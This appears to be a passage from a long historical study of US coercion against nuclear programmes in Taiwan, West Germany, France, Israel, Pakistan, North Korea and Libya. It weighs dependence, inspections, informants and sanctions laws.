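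Soon afterwards someone, probably an IAEA inspector, told an American official about an exit port in the pond where the reactor's spent fuel cooled. IAEA safeguards did not cover the port, so the institute could have used it to remove fuel unseen. Inspectors had found no evidence that it had done so.

In late March Washington sent Unger a script for a meeting with Chiang. Taiwan was to shut down the reactor for the time being, hand its plutonium to the United States, and place all its nuclear facilities, present and future, under the two countries' nuclear agreement. It also had to end any work that could lead to weapons-usable material. As in South Korea, the United States asked for more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty required. Burr (2007) notes in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* that the State Department also supplied a draft of the reply it wanted from Chiang.

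Most of the meeting's record is still secret, including any penalty Unger threatened. Chiang gave in by April. His government cancelled the Dutch deal, closed the hot lab and stopped the reactor, telling all but a few of the institute's staff that the stoppage was routine maintenance. Unger thought the leadership was making an "honest, albeit reluctant" effort. He advised Washington to be considerate to Victor Cheng, Taiwan's senior nuclear official, on his coming visit, in order to strengthen the moderates against colleagues who resented the concessions.

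The State Department cable *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (December 1977) set out US terms for restarting the reactor. Taiwan would ship the spent fuel to a site the United States chose and pay for the transport. Until then, the IAEA would measure the fuel, watch workers move it into dry storage and seal each container. Taiwan could keep no more than about 50 fuel elements, a quarter of the reactor's core, in the pond at any time. American inspectors would continue to have "unlimited access" to all nuclear facilities.

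These terms gave Taiwan an incentive to comply, because it could then have its reactor back. They also left Taiwan with its source of plutonium. The State Department wanted to convert the reactor to low-enriched fuel, which would have made it less useful for weapons, but agreed to let it run on natural uranium for up to two years in the meantime.

### Laser enrichment and the threat to nuclear exports

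An American team returned in July 1978 and this time visited the Chungshan Institute, whose director had not wanted the visit. The team found research related to laser isotope separation, which enriches uranium by using finely tuned lasers to pick out uranium-235 atoms. Burr describes this as worrying evidence of a secret enrichment programme, but a US intelligence briefing written around September found no evidence of a weapons programme or of an attempt to make bomb material.

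Congress had just given the Carter administration a stronger threat with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which let the government suspend nuclear exports to a country that violated its agreements. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance used this threat in a letter to Chiang, by then president. The letter, declassified only in 2015, is in the State Department cable *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978). Vance accepted that Taiwan had not deliberately evaded its promises, since the status of laser work had been unclear. But the work had raised doubts about whether Washington could support a pending export licence for more power reactors, and he warned that another such case would force it to consider ending all nuclear exports to Taiwan.

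Vance's officials wanted Taiwan to stop all laser enrichment work and to promise that no Taiwanese scientist would work on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production at home or abroad. They also complained that, fifteen months after the 1977 agreement, the institute had still not converted a laboratory designed to make plutonium metal.

Unger had never seen Chiang so annoyed. Chiang refused to discuss the letter and said that the Americans should take his word. He complained that Taiwan's vulnerability allowed them to treat it "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Within a week he gave them the assurances they had asked for, saying that Taiwan was doing no work on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production and had "no intention whatsoever" of developing a nuclear weapon.

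In 1976 the United States protested about the purchase of a reprocessing plant. By 1978 it was objecting to work at a much earlier stage, including laboratory research that even its own officials placed in a "grey area". Objecting earlier probably made the demands easier to meet, as Schelling's argument about timing suggests, but American officials could make them only because Taiwan let them inside the laboratories.

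### Leverage without an alliance

In January 1979 the United States recognised the communist government in Beijing and closed its embassy in Taipei. American troops, in Taiwan since 1955, left that year, and the mutual defence treaty ended (Taipei Times, 2019). This should have weakened American pressure, because the United States could no longer threaten to end the alliance. Some officials in Taipei drew this conclusion. The embassy reported in January that a senior official had told a defence symposium, against considerable opposition, that Taiwan needed nuclear weapons and should not "keep the promise strictly and suffer".

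But Taiwan still depended on American weapons. Burr argues that Chiang conceded in 1978 partly because he knew US recognition of Beijing was coming and would leave the island reliant on American arms sales and whatever protection the United States still chose to offer. In some ways, an informal commitment may give a patron more leverage than a treaty, because the patron can reduce its support without breaking a legal promise.

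Taiwan's dependence on the United States for nuclear power was growing. Its government saw reactors as a way to escape its reliance on imported oil, and the US Export-Import Bank offered attractive loans for them, according to the Multinational Monitor (1986). But the reactors needed enriched uranium, so Taiwan partly replaced its dependence on oil with dependence on nuclear fuel. The United States also kept some control over other suppliers. When West German firms wanted to join Taiwanese reactor projects in 1980, American officials told the West German government that the United States would have to approve the additions and that Taiwan's nonproliferation promises would apply to German equipment too.

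In December 1978 American officials were already drafting a confidential assurance that Taiwan still considered itself bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and by its secret promises of 1976 to 1978. The inspections also continued, and a team that visited in May 1979 found the institute's staff "highly cooperative".

Taiwan was less cooperative about the research reactor. The State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program* lists talks from 1977 onwards on converting the reactor and removing its fuel. In October 1980 the institute criticised the American conversion plan and proposed only a partial conversion. Taiwan did not agree in writing to a work plan until 1982. Most of the spent fuel was still in Taiwan in the late 1980s, so the secret programme had fuel to reprocess.

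### Chang Hsien-yi and the 1988 shutdown

In the 1980s Taiwan began building a secret reprocessing plant much larger than the old hot lab. Its scientists also resumed weapons design, which the 1977 agreement had halted only temporarily. Taiwan exploited ambiguities in the agreement, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The United States had kept Taiwan from building ballistic missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon to China, but it unwittingly helped develop the fighter aircraft that Taiwan planned to use instead. Lo and Chung report in *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China* that Chang Hsien-yi, the nuclear institute's deputy director, later said the aircraft would have carried a small bomb in an auxiliary fuel tank.

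Chang, a colonel who had trained in the United States, led the work on computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions. He told his story to Cheung in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. In 1969 or 1970 he turned down a lunch invitation from a caller he later realised was from the CIA. When the agency approached him again in 1980, he agreed to talk, partly because he believed China's warning that it would use force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons. He became a regular informant in 1984. Every few months he met a case officer in safe houses around Taipei, where he described the institute's projects and confirmed or corrected other intelligence. He also photographed sensitive documents.

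In January 1988 the CIA took Chang and his family to the United States. Officials feared that his information was specific enough for Taiwan to identify him, which would have led to an embarrassing trial, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*. President Chiang died the same month.

Historians explain the timing of the American move somewhat differently. Cheung writes that the Reagan administration used Chiang's death to press his reformist successor, Lee Teng-hui. Albright and Stricker date the decision to 1987, when Chiang was dying, Taiwan was preparing to move from martial law to elections, and American officials feared that General Hau might seize power and order weapons to be built. Both may be right, since Washington could have decided to act before Chiang died and then found Lee easier to persuade.

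American specialists visited the institute soon after Chang left and found that it had violated the earlier agreements by building a hot cell, a shielded room for handling radioactive material. They found no sign that Taiwan had separated plutonium there. The United States told Lee to dismantle the cell, close the Taiwan Research Reactor for good and sign another renunciation of nuclear weapons. Taiwan handed over its heavy water and filled the secret reprocessing plant with concrete, which took 50 trucks and most of the island's daily concrete output. By late 1988 the American government no longer had serious concerns about the programme.

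Experts told Cheung that Taiwan had been close to completing its programme. This may be true of the design work, but without a finished reprocessing plant Taiwan could not have met General Hau's timetable.

### Dependence, informants and inspection

Taiwan's dependence on the United States explains why it gave in each time. Albright and Stricker argue that it had to choose between American support and going it alone, which would have deprived it of reactor fuel and goods its defence and civilian industries needed. They add that Taiwan disarmed without settling its conflict with China or fully trusting the United States to defend it. South Korea gave up its programme for good around the time President Reagan promised to keep American troops there, whereas Taiwan had lost its American troops and defence treaty nine years before the final shutdown. This is fairly strong evidence that a dependent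 state may comply even when its patron offers little reassurance.

Taiwan relied on the United States throughout these years and had little that Washington badly needed, since its chip industry was still young. Yet it resumed forbidden work within months of its 1976 pledge and again in the 1980s. In the political scientist Nicholas Miller's reading, Taiwan underestimated the American threat. The mistake was perhaps understandable, because the penalties for being caught had been mild. After each of the three confrontations in the 1970s, Taiwan lost the project the Americans had discovered and made a new promise, but it kept its power reactors and its fuel supply. If Taiwan's leaders expected nothing worse, they had little reason not to start another secret project.

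The timing of American pressure depended on what the United States knew. It had information from a historian in 1966, a German diplomat in 1972, IAEA inspectors in 1976 and 1977, its own teams in 1977 and 1978, and Chang in the 1980s. It probably had other spies too, since Albright and Stricker found that Chang, contrary to a common assumption, was not an agent in the 1970s. Albright told Cheung that Taiwanese officials had been very good at presenting weapons research as civilian work, and that Chang gave the Americans evidence they could not deny.

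Inspectors were less successful on their own. American teams had the right to unlimited access to Taiwan's nuclear facilities from 1977, yet Taiwan began a large reprocessing plant without declaring it. Such access is of limited use if inspectors don't know where all the facilities are. Inspection had worked better in the 1970s, when the suspicious activity was mostly at known sites. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (Institute for Science and International Security, 1997) describes how the IAEA responded to what it found there by installing more cameras and checking the irradiated fuel.

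We can't fully separate the effects of dependence from those of inspection, since Taiwan accepted such intrusive visits only because it depended on the country that demanded them. It seems likely that informants and inspectors made the American confrontations possible, and that dependence made Taiwan yield to them. If Chang had refused the CIA a second time, Taiwan might have finished the reprocessing plant before the Americans had enough evidence to object.

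The 1988 settlement also physically removed more of the programme than the earlier ones had. In 1977 the United States had let the reactor restart and left its spent fuel in Taiwan. After 1988 the reactor stayed shut, and most of the fuel left the island within a few years. Albright and Stricker think Taiwan is unlikely ever to revive the programme, though they estimate that it could rebuild the facilities and expertise in several years if it felt threatened enough.

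## West Germany, France, Israel and Pakistan, 1954–1998

Dependence on the United States has not always stopped friendly governments from building nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan gave in to a patron they could not replace, and West Germany gave up the option of nuclear weapons in 1969, but France, Israel and Pakistan all built them.

### West Germany and the American troops

In 1954, as part of the settlement that let it rearm and join NATO, West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer did not regard the promise as permanent. In July 1956 the New York Times reported that the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the army by a third. According to *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018), Adenauer saw the American troops in his country as the main proof that the United States would defend it, and he wrote to the secretary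 of state that Europe was losing confidence in American reliability. He made his atomic affairs minister, Franz Josef Strauss, minister of defence, and joined France and Italy in a short-lived project to develop nuclear weapons. Park Chung-hee reacted similarly to an American withdrawal in the 1970s.

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that reassuring a leader like Adenauer may not be enough to stop him from seeking a bomb. An ally in danger can never be certain that its patron will stay, so it will want a bomb as well as a guarantee. The patron therefore has to threaten to abandon the ally if it builds the bomb, and promise to keep defending it if it does not. On this theory, the threat works if the ally depends heavily on the patron's forces.

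Gerzhoy applies the theory to the 1960s in an account summarized on Good Authority, a political science site. President Kennedy threatened to withdraw American forces rapidly if West Germany tried to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 West Germany disavowed nuclear cooperation with France and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all but underground tests. Its leaders later balked at the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In February 1968 Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, warned a visiting parliamentary leader, Rainer Barzel, that a German bomb would "tear apart the alliance" and that Germany "might well be destroyed". The United States also promised to keep protecting West Germany if it forwent nuclear weapons. West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969.

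Kennedy told the British that he would think about "hauling out" of Europe if West Germany broke its 1954 promise, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*.

Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, found Gerzhoy's account convincing. He thought it explained why twelve of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection. West Germany wanted its own nuclear weapons even though it had a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops and physical access to American nuclear weapons on its soil. But Miller asked how much assurance an ally needs. Gerzhoy stresses troops and consultation on strategy, yet West Germany became interested in the bomb again after Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force, a plan for NATO members to operate nuclear missiles jointly.

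Miller also asked why allies start weapons programmes if they can expect their patron to punish them. In West Germany's case, he argues that Adenauer had little reason to expect such harsh pressure because the United States had no reputation for enforcing nonproliferation until the 1970s.

Lanoszka doubts that the threats decided the matter. He notes that the United States also used its troops as leverage over money. Washington wanted the West Germans to buy American weapons to offset the dollars that American soldiers were spending in West Germany. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told them that the United States could not otherwise afford to keep its forces there. They promised to pay and then fell behind. In the first year of a 1964 agreement they paid $267 million of the $1.14 billion due. If they did not believe the troops would leave over money, they may not have believed it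 over a treaty either, though a German bomb would have alarmed Washington much more than a late payment.

The evidence on Rostow's warning is also weak. Barzel left it out of his memorandum to Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger. In late August 1968 Kiesinger asked his diplomats what would happen if West Germany refused to sign, and the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* describes their answers. The ambassador to NATO thought the alliance would face a "severe stress test" but that West Germany would get through it. The disarmament commissioner expected little more from the Americans than "a certain annoyance" among Democrats. Both men opposed the treaty, so they had reason to play down the risk. Egon Bahr, Foreign Minister Willy Brandt's chief adviser, thought West Germany could not afford to act against its protector.

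Kiesinger never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His coalition was so divided that he put off the decision until after the September 1969 election, which made Brandt chancellor. Brandt wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, and signing the treaty made that policy credible. By then the Nixon administration was applying little pressure, and according to one American document, this "absence of pressure" had made the treaty less of an emotional issue in Germany.

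The treaty also required West Germany to give up much less than the United States later asked of South Korea and Taiwan. The superpowers agreed to an initial term of 25 years and to let European inspectors carry out the checks, and West Germany kept the right to enrich and reprocess. According to a 1966 intelligence estimate, released with State Department papers on the treaty, West Germany could produce enough material for a weapon within two years. It kept roughly that capability afterwards, which may be why Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*, calls the German nuclear question only "seemingly settled" in 1969.

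West Germany's dependence on the United States probably made it impossible to refuse the NPT in the long run. Kiesinger said in 1969 that there was "nothing you can do against a superpower" and that the country would have to sign in the end. But Lanoszka explains the timing better than Gerzhoy, because West Germany signed once a chancellor with his own reasons to sign took office.

### Why denying help did not stop France

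France had started work on a bomb before Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958, and it tested one in the Algerian desert in February 1960. The United States gave it almost no help. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred sharing American nuclear secrets even with Britain, a partner in the wartime bomb project. Congress relaxed the law in 1958 for allies that had already made substantial progress, in practice only Britain. Kennedy's secretary of state told him that the United States opposed the French force because it might encourage West Germany to build one.

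But France did not need much from the United States. It mined its own uranium, built reactors that could run on it without enrichment, and separated the plutonium itself. Washington could not hold up a fuel shipment, as it later could with South Korea's Kori-1 reactor. In the mid-1960s, American officials temporarily blocked the export of large computers that French weapons scientists wanted, but France still exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1968.

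The United States could still have threatened to stop defending France, but the threat would have been hard to believe. France lies behind West Germany, so an army that held off the Soviet Union in Germany would protect France too. De Gaulle also wanted fewer Americans in France. In March 1966 he took the country out of NATO's integrated command and told American forces to leave, so threatening to withdraw them was pointless.

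Denial was even less useful against de Gaulle because he wanted France to be independent of the United States, and each American refusal gave him another argument for independence. He also turned down help when Kennedy offered him Polaris missiles in December 1962 on terms similar to Britain's. Badalassi and Gloriant call the independence that the bomb gave France partly illusory, since France still belonged to an alliance that relied on American power. They contrast France with West Germany, where the lack of a national deterrent and the division of the country reinforced a sense of dependence.

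### Kennedy, Nixon and Dimona

France also supplied Israel with the reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert. American intelligence identified the reactor shortly before Kennedy took office in January 1961, and American scientists toured the site in 1961 and 1962. Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* describes how the Israelis stage-managed these visits, which raised more suspicion. In January 1963 intelligence analysts predicted that the reactor could soon make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year.

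In April Kennedy asked for inspections every six months. The State Department wanted them that often because Israel could otherwise remove the fuel between visits, when the fuel was best suited to making weapons-grade plutonium. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion replied with letters about the danger from Egypt, Syria and Iraq, which had just announced a military union, and asked for an American security guarantee. Kennedy refused because favouring Israel so clearly would damage relations with the Arab states.

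Kennedy's threat was blunter than anything in the American instructions on South Korea twelve years later. A letter dated 15 June warned that American support for Israel "could be seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about Dimona. Ben-Gurion resigned before the ambassador could deliver it, so Kennedy sent almost the same text to his successor, Levi Eshkol, in July. The National Security Archive's *The Kennedy/Ben Gurion/Eshkol Nuclear Exchange* calls the message in effect an ultimatum, and notes that Israel had broken no law or agreement and that the United States had not helped build the reactor. Eshkol took more than six weeks to answer, then accepted regular visits in principle but avoided promising two a year.

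Kennedy was killed that November. American scientists visited Dimona once a year from 1964 to 1969, but the declassified State Department papers suggest that the visits did little to hold Israel back. Israel made its weapons breakthrough during those years. An official at the US Atomic Energy Commission had warned beforehand that visitors without access to the plant's records could not account for its nuclear material.

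By Gerzhoy's theory, Kennedy used only half of the method, because he threatened to reduce support but would not offer a guarantee in exchange for restraint. Israel also depended on the United States much less than West Germany did, since no American troops defended it and France was still its main arms supplier. Johnson supported the inspections but was less willing than Kennedy to confront Israel. His officials tried offering arms in return for nuclear restraint, as Makreeta Lahti describes in a dissertation on American policy towards West Germany and Israel.

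By 1969 Israel relied more heavily on American weapons, which gave the United States more leverage. Some of Nixon's officials wanted to hold back Phantom fighter jets until Israel gave assurances about nuclear weapons, but Nixon decided against it. In September he met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone at the White House. Neither government has published a record of the conversation, but historians have inferred from later papers that the two reached an understanding: Israel would not test a weapon or announce that it had one, and the United States would stop pressing it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nixon also ended the inspections.

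An undeclared Israeli bomb gave the Arab states less reason to seek their own or to ask the Soviet Union for nuclear protection than a declared one would have. Nixon also saw Israel as a counterweight to Soviet-armed Egypt and Syria, and withholding the jets would have weakened Israel. The United States gave up most of its demand at about the time Israel had become dependent enough for a threat to hurt.

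### Laws meant to force a president's hand

Nixon could make this bargain quietly because no law required him to punish Israel. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, Congress tried to limit that discretion. The Symington Amendment of 1976 cut off aid over uninspected enrichment equipment. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 extended the penalty to reprocessing equipment, and to any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers that exploded a nuclear device.

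Congress made the Glenn Amendment stricter in 1994. Grimmett (2001), in *Nuclear Sanctions*, explains that after a nuclear test the president must end most aid, all arms sales and government credit. He must also stop American banks from lending to the offending government, except for food purchases, and oppose loans to it from bodies such as the World Bank. He can delay the penalties for 30 days of a congressional session but cannot waive them on his own.

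The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which Secretary of State Vance used to threaten Taiwan, also required countries without recognised nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities if they wanted American reactors or fuel. India refused, but in 1980 President Carter used the Act's waiver to send fuel for an American-built power station there. The Soviet Union had by then invaded Afghanistan, and Carter did not want to push India closer to Moscow. The Senate let the shipment go ahead by 48 votes to 46.

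### Pakistan's aid is cut, restored and cut again

In April 1979 Carter suspended aid under the Symington Amendment because Pakistan was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a route for supplying the Afghan resistance. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to a package worth $3.2 billion over several years, along with the sale of 40 F-16 fighters. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2001), Congress waived the Symington Amendment that year on national security grounds. Another package of about $4 billion came later in the decade.

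Hathaway (2000) notes in *Confrontation and Retreat* that US aid to Pakistan could continue from 1982 to 1990 only because presidents used waivers. Pakistan meanwhile kept enriching uranium. Its leaders told Washington that they were staying below 5 per cent, but they went above it.

In 1985 Congress added the Pressler Amendment, which applied only to Pakistan. Before sending military aid, the president had to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. This let Congress continue the aid while setting a limit at possession of a finished bomb. Pakistan could come very close to having one without losing the aid, as long as the president was willing to certify that it had stopped short.

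Presidents certified Pakistan every year through October 1989. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan that February. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush did not certify, and aid and arms sales stopped. Senator Larry Pressler told the Senate in 1995 that 28 F-16s Pakistan had ordered were still undelivered (Congressional Record, 1995). The Soviet withdrawal had made certification much less valuable to the United States, but it may not fully explain the change, because American officials believed that Pakistan had moved closer to a usable weapon in 1990.

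India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. President Clinton urged Pakistan not to respond and offered to restore aid, but Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May and a sixth two days later. Clinton could not threaten to cut off military aid, because it had been gone for almost eight years. He could still threaten to block lending, and the Glenn Amendment required him to block it once Pakistan tested. The amendment's sanctions had been used for the first time earlier that month, against India.

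The sanctions soon began to weaken. In July Congress exempted the credits that help foreign buyers pay for American farm products. In October it let Clinton waive many of the other penalties for a year, and in 1999 it removed the time limit. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help with Afghanistan again, and President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions.

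### When the coercer needs the target for something else

American aid to Pakistan peaked in the 1980s, when Pakistan had the least reason to fear losing it over its bomb program. The aid made Pakistan more dependent, but it also reflected how much the United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Measuring dependence by aid alone would therefore have overstated American leverage. That leverage depended on how much each side would lose from a break, and Pakistan's leaders could see that the United States would lose its main route to the Afghan resistance.

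Automatic penalties are supposed to deal with this problem by taking the choice away from the president, but Congress shared his priorities in Afghanistan and waived its own law. The Glenn Amendment had the opposite weakness because, as Grimmett points out, it set no conditions for ending the sanctions. It might frighten a government that had not yet tested, but one that had tested could not earn relief under it by giving up its bombs.

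Competing priorities explain the Israeli and Pakistani cases well, but they explain the French case less well because France could supply most of its own needs and would have had much of NATO's protection whatever it did. In West Germany, competing priorities made an open threat to withdraw troops hard to believe, since leaving would have exposed the rest of Western Europe to the Soviet Union.

What the United States stood to lose by carrying out its threats may also help explain why pressure worked on South Korea and Taiwan. By the late 1970s the United States was moving towards recognising China and needed Taiwan less, which made its threats to stop nuclear exports credible. South Korea mattered more to American strategy, but the firmest threat against Park was to withhold the Kori-2 financing, which Washington could do without changing its troop deployments. Cutting off Pakistan in the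 1980s would have meant giving up its main supply route to the Afghan resistance in the middle of a war.

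## North Korea and Libya, 1985–2026

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union would not otherwise consider selling it power reactors. Canada had used the same condition to get South Korea to ratify the treaty ten years earlier. But the Soviet Union collapsed before it supplied any reactors, and by then North Korea could make plutonium without outside help, as Hecker (2010) explains in *Lessons learned from the North Korean nuclear crises*. Its small reactor at Yongbyon started up in 1986, ran on natural uranium and produced about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. Washington had no fuel shipments to withhold from North Korea, as had been the case with France.

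Libya, like North Korea, was an isolated adversary of the United States. Both countries were under sanctions, and both had rulers who suspected that the United States wanted to remove them from power. Libya secretly bought nuclear equipment abroad, but in December 2003 it gave all of it up. Isolation and insecurity alone therefore can't explain why North Korea kept its bombs.

### The Agreed Framework

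In 1992 North Korea let IAEA inspectors into Yongbyon, and their measurements did not match what it had declared. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 it unloaded reactor fuel containing an estimated 20 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. The Clinton administration threatened to seek UN sanctions, and the two countries came close to war before former President Jimmy Carter brokered a freeze of the North's nuclear program.

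The Agreed Framework followed in October 1994. North Korea was to freeze and eventually dismantle its reactor, its reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction, according to KEDO, the international consortium set up to carry out the deal. In return, the United States would arrange two light-water reactors by 2003, and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was finished. North Korea was also to receive formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, according to NTI, an American nonproliferation organisation. North Korea would have had to import the enriched fuel that light-water reactors need, which would have given its suppliers the kind of control that the United States had over South Korea's Kori-1.

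The plutonium freeze lasted eight years, with inspectors watching. The United States saw the deal mainly as a way to stop a weapons programme, while North Korea cared most about the clauses on normal diplomatic and economic relations. Many in Congress thought the deal rewarded bad behaviour and would not fund parts of it, so the oil came late and the reactors fell far behind schedule. North Korea meanwhile looked into enriching uranium, and in 1998 it fired a long-range rocket over Japan.

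The old fuel also stayed in a pool at Yongbyon, awaiting removal. As in Taiwan after 1977, the settlement left the plutonium where the government could get at it.

Relations had improved by October 2000, when North Korea's second-ranking official visited the White House and both sides declared they had no "hostile intent". Three months later George W. Bush became president, and his administration strongly opposed the agreement.

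### Collapse, withdrawal and the first test

In October 2002 James Kelly, a US assistant secretary of state, flew to Pyongyang with intelligence about a secret enrichment programme, according to the Center for American Progress. Kang Sok-ju, the first vice foreign minister, told the Americans that if North Korea disarmed under US pressure it would end up "like Yugoslavia or Afghanistan's Taliban, to be beaten to death". On 14 November the United States and its allies suspended the oil shipments, according to *Did North Korea Cheat*. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and resumed separating plutonium.

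That March, President Bush said the United States had honoured its side of the agreement and North Korea had not, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. He was right about North Korea. *Getting the Balance Right* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) also concludes that North Korea pursued enrichment in violation of its pledge, but notes that the United States was behind on its own commitments.

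Ending the deal may not have been a sensible response. In October 2002 North Korea had no nuclear weapons, at most a few kilograms of separated plutonium and only a fledgling centrifuge programme, according to the Berggruen Institute's *We are teetering on the edge of a hinge point*. The Americans gave up a working freeze on plutonium to punish enrichment work that was years from producing a bomb.

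China then pressed North Korea into the six-party talks with the United States, South Korea, Japan and Russia. In September 2005 North Korea agreed in principle to give up its weapons, and the United States said it had no intention of attacking. At about the same time the US Treasury imposed financial sanctions, which North Korea treated as a breach of the agreement. It left the talks and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The explosion yielded slightly less than one kiloton, compared with about 21 at Nagasaki.

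The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within days. Later that year the Bush administration began the direct negotiations it had refused for six years. North Korea concluded that the test had led to these talks, although Hecker suspects that the Republicans' defeat in the 2006 congressional elections mattered more.

### UN sanctions and the summits, 2006–2019

The early UN sanctions mostly covered weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries. The Security Council did not ban North Korea's main exports, including coal and iron, until 2016 and 2017. Those bans sharply reduced exports, from $1.77 billion in 2017 (The Korea Times, *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025*, 2026) to the $200 million range in 2018 (조, *코트라 "지난해 북한 무역 16% 증가"*, a Korean-language broadcast for Voice of America).

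North Korea already had an arsenal when the UN Security Council applied its heaviest pressure, ten years after the first test. *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021) estimates that it had enough material for four to six bombs in 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020. Complying therefore meant handing over finished weapons, whereas South Korea had complied by cancelling a contract.

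In September 2017 North Korea tested what was probably a hydrogen bomb, with a yield of 200 to 250 kilotons. In November it launched a missile that could reach anywhere in the United States. President Trump threatened "fire and fury", and his advisers debated a limited strike on North Korea's missile and nuclear sites. The next year Kim Jong Un, who had inherited power in 2011, suspended nuclear and long-range missile tests and met Trump in Singapore. Trump postponed military exercises with South Korea.

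Trump and Kim met again in Hanoi in February 2019. Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United States lifted the main sanctions passed since 2016. Trump wanted more, partly because North Korea also enriched uranium elsewhere, and they left without a deal. Kim's request is good evidence that the export bans hurt. But in return he would give up only part of his capacity to make new bombs, and none of the bombs he already had.

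Sanctions may not have brought Kim to the summits. He had just demonstrated a powerful bomb and a missile that could reach America, so he could stop testing for a while. Hecker and Serbin argue more generally in *Hinge Points* that technical results and diplomacy affected each other, and that North Korea sometimes turned to talks when it needed time to fix a failure.

### The arsenal in 2026

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that North Korea had assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough material for at least 90. South Korea's defence minister said in August that North Korea might have up to 120, and a South Korean think tank had earlier suggested as many as 150 (Jung, 2025, *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*). The estimates differ so much because nobody outside the country knows how much uranium it has enriched. *North Korea's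 Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) cites estimates that it can make enough material for 7 to 18 more weapons a year.

A 2022 law declared North Korea's nuclear status irreversible, and the constitution has included the country's nuclear policy since 2023. In March 2026 parliament revised the constitution again to describe the country as a "responsible nuclear weapons state" and strengthen Kim's authority over the weapons. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reported that the government published the text in November. Later that month Kim called the country's nuclear status "absolutely inviolable" and said he would regard any challenge to it as a declaration of war, according to *North Korea's Kim calls for further expansion of nuclear programme* (Anews, 2026).

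Kim could have the constitution rewritten whenever he liked, so it binds him little, though it does make backing down more humiliating. Lim Eul-chul, a South Korean professor quoted in 24hod.sk's *Kim chce rozšíriť možnosti použitia jadrových zbraní* (2026), thinks North Korea has formally stopped offering to trade its arsenal for recognition or sanctions relief, and that any future talks would be about arms control.

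### Dependence on China

China accounted for 98.2 per cent of North Korea's recorded trade in 2025. By that measure, North Korea is more dependent on one country than South Korea or Taiwan ever was on the United States. But only China can use that dependence as leverage, and it has never threatened to do so fully.

Most analysts think Chinese leaders fear that a collapse in North Korea would send refugees across the border and leave a united Korea allied with the United States. Han adds that China sees the North Korean arsenal as a useful counterweight to American influence. Carrying out the one threat that might work would therefore hurt China badly, much as abandoning Pakistan during the Afghan war would have hurt the United States.

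China has used some of its leverage. It got North Korea into the six-party talks and voted for the export bans, and the fall in exports in 2018 could not have happened without its cooperation. Since then it has let trade recover. A South Korean institute found that the central government still formally observes the sanctions while local authorities near the border do business in a grey zone, according to VOA's *북중 교역 회복에도 무역적자 심화* (2026). North Korea has also found goods the bans do not cover, such as processed feathers and down, which made up 43.9 per cent of its exports in 2025. Its exports that year totalled $469 million, still only about a quarter of the 2017 figure.

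Trade is also a small part of the North Korean economy, as the German broadcaster DW points out, whereas South Korea's trade is equivalent to about 80 per cent of its economy. The North Korean government could let its people bear the loss of trade. In the 1990s it survived the end of Soviet aid and a famine.

North Korea's leaders did not trust their protectors either. The Cuban missile crisis made them doubt that the Soviet Union would stand by an ally, and China refused to share its nuclear secrets with them after its 1964 test. In the early 1990s Russia and China recognised South Korea. Park Chung-hee had similar doubts about the United States, but he still had American troops and loans to lose, whereas by 1992 North Korea had lost most of what Moscow had given it.

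### What Russia changed after 2022

Russia voted for the UN sanctions on North Korea in 2016 and 2017. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, it needed ammunition and later soldiers, and North Korea supplied both. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. It also signed a treaty with North Korea that Han describes as a de facto military alliance. The sanctions are still in force, but the Security Council no longer has experts investigating who breaks them, and new sanctions are very unlikely to pass.

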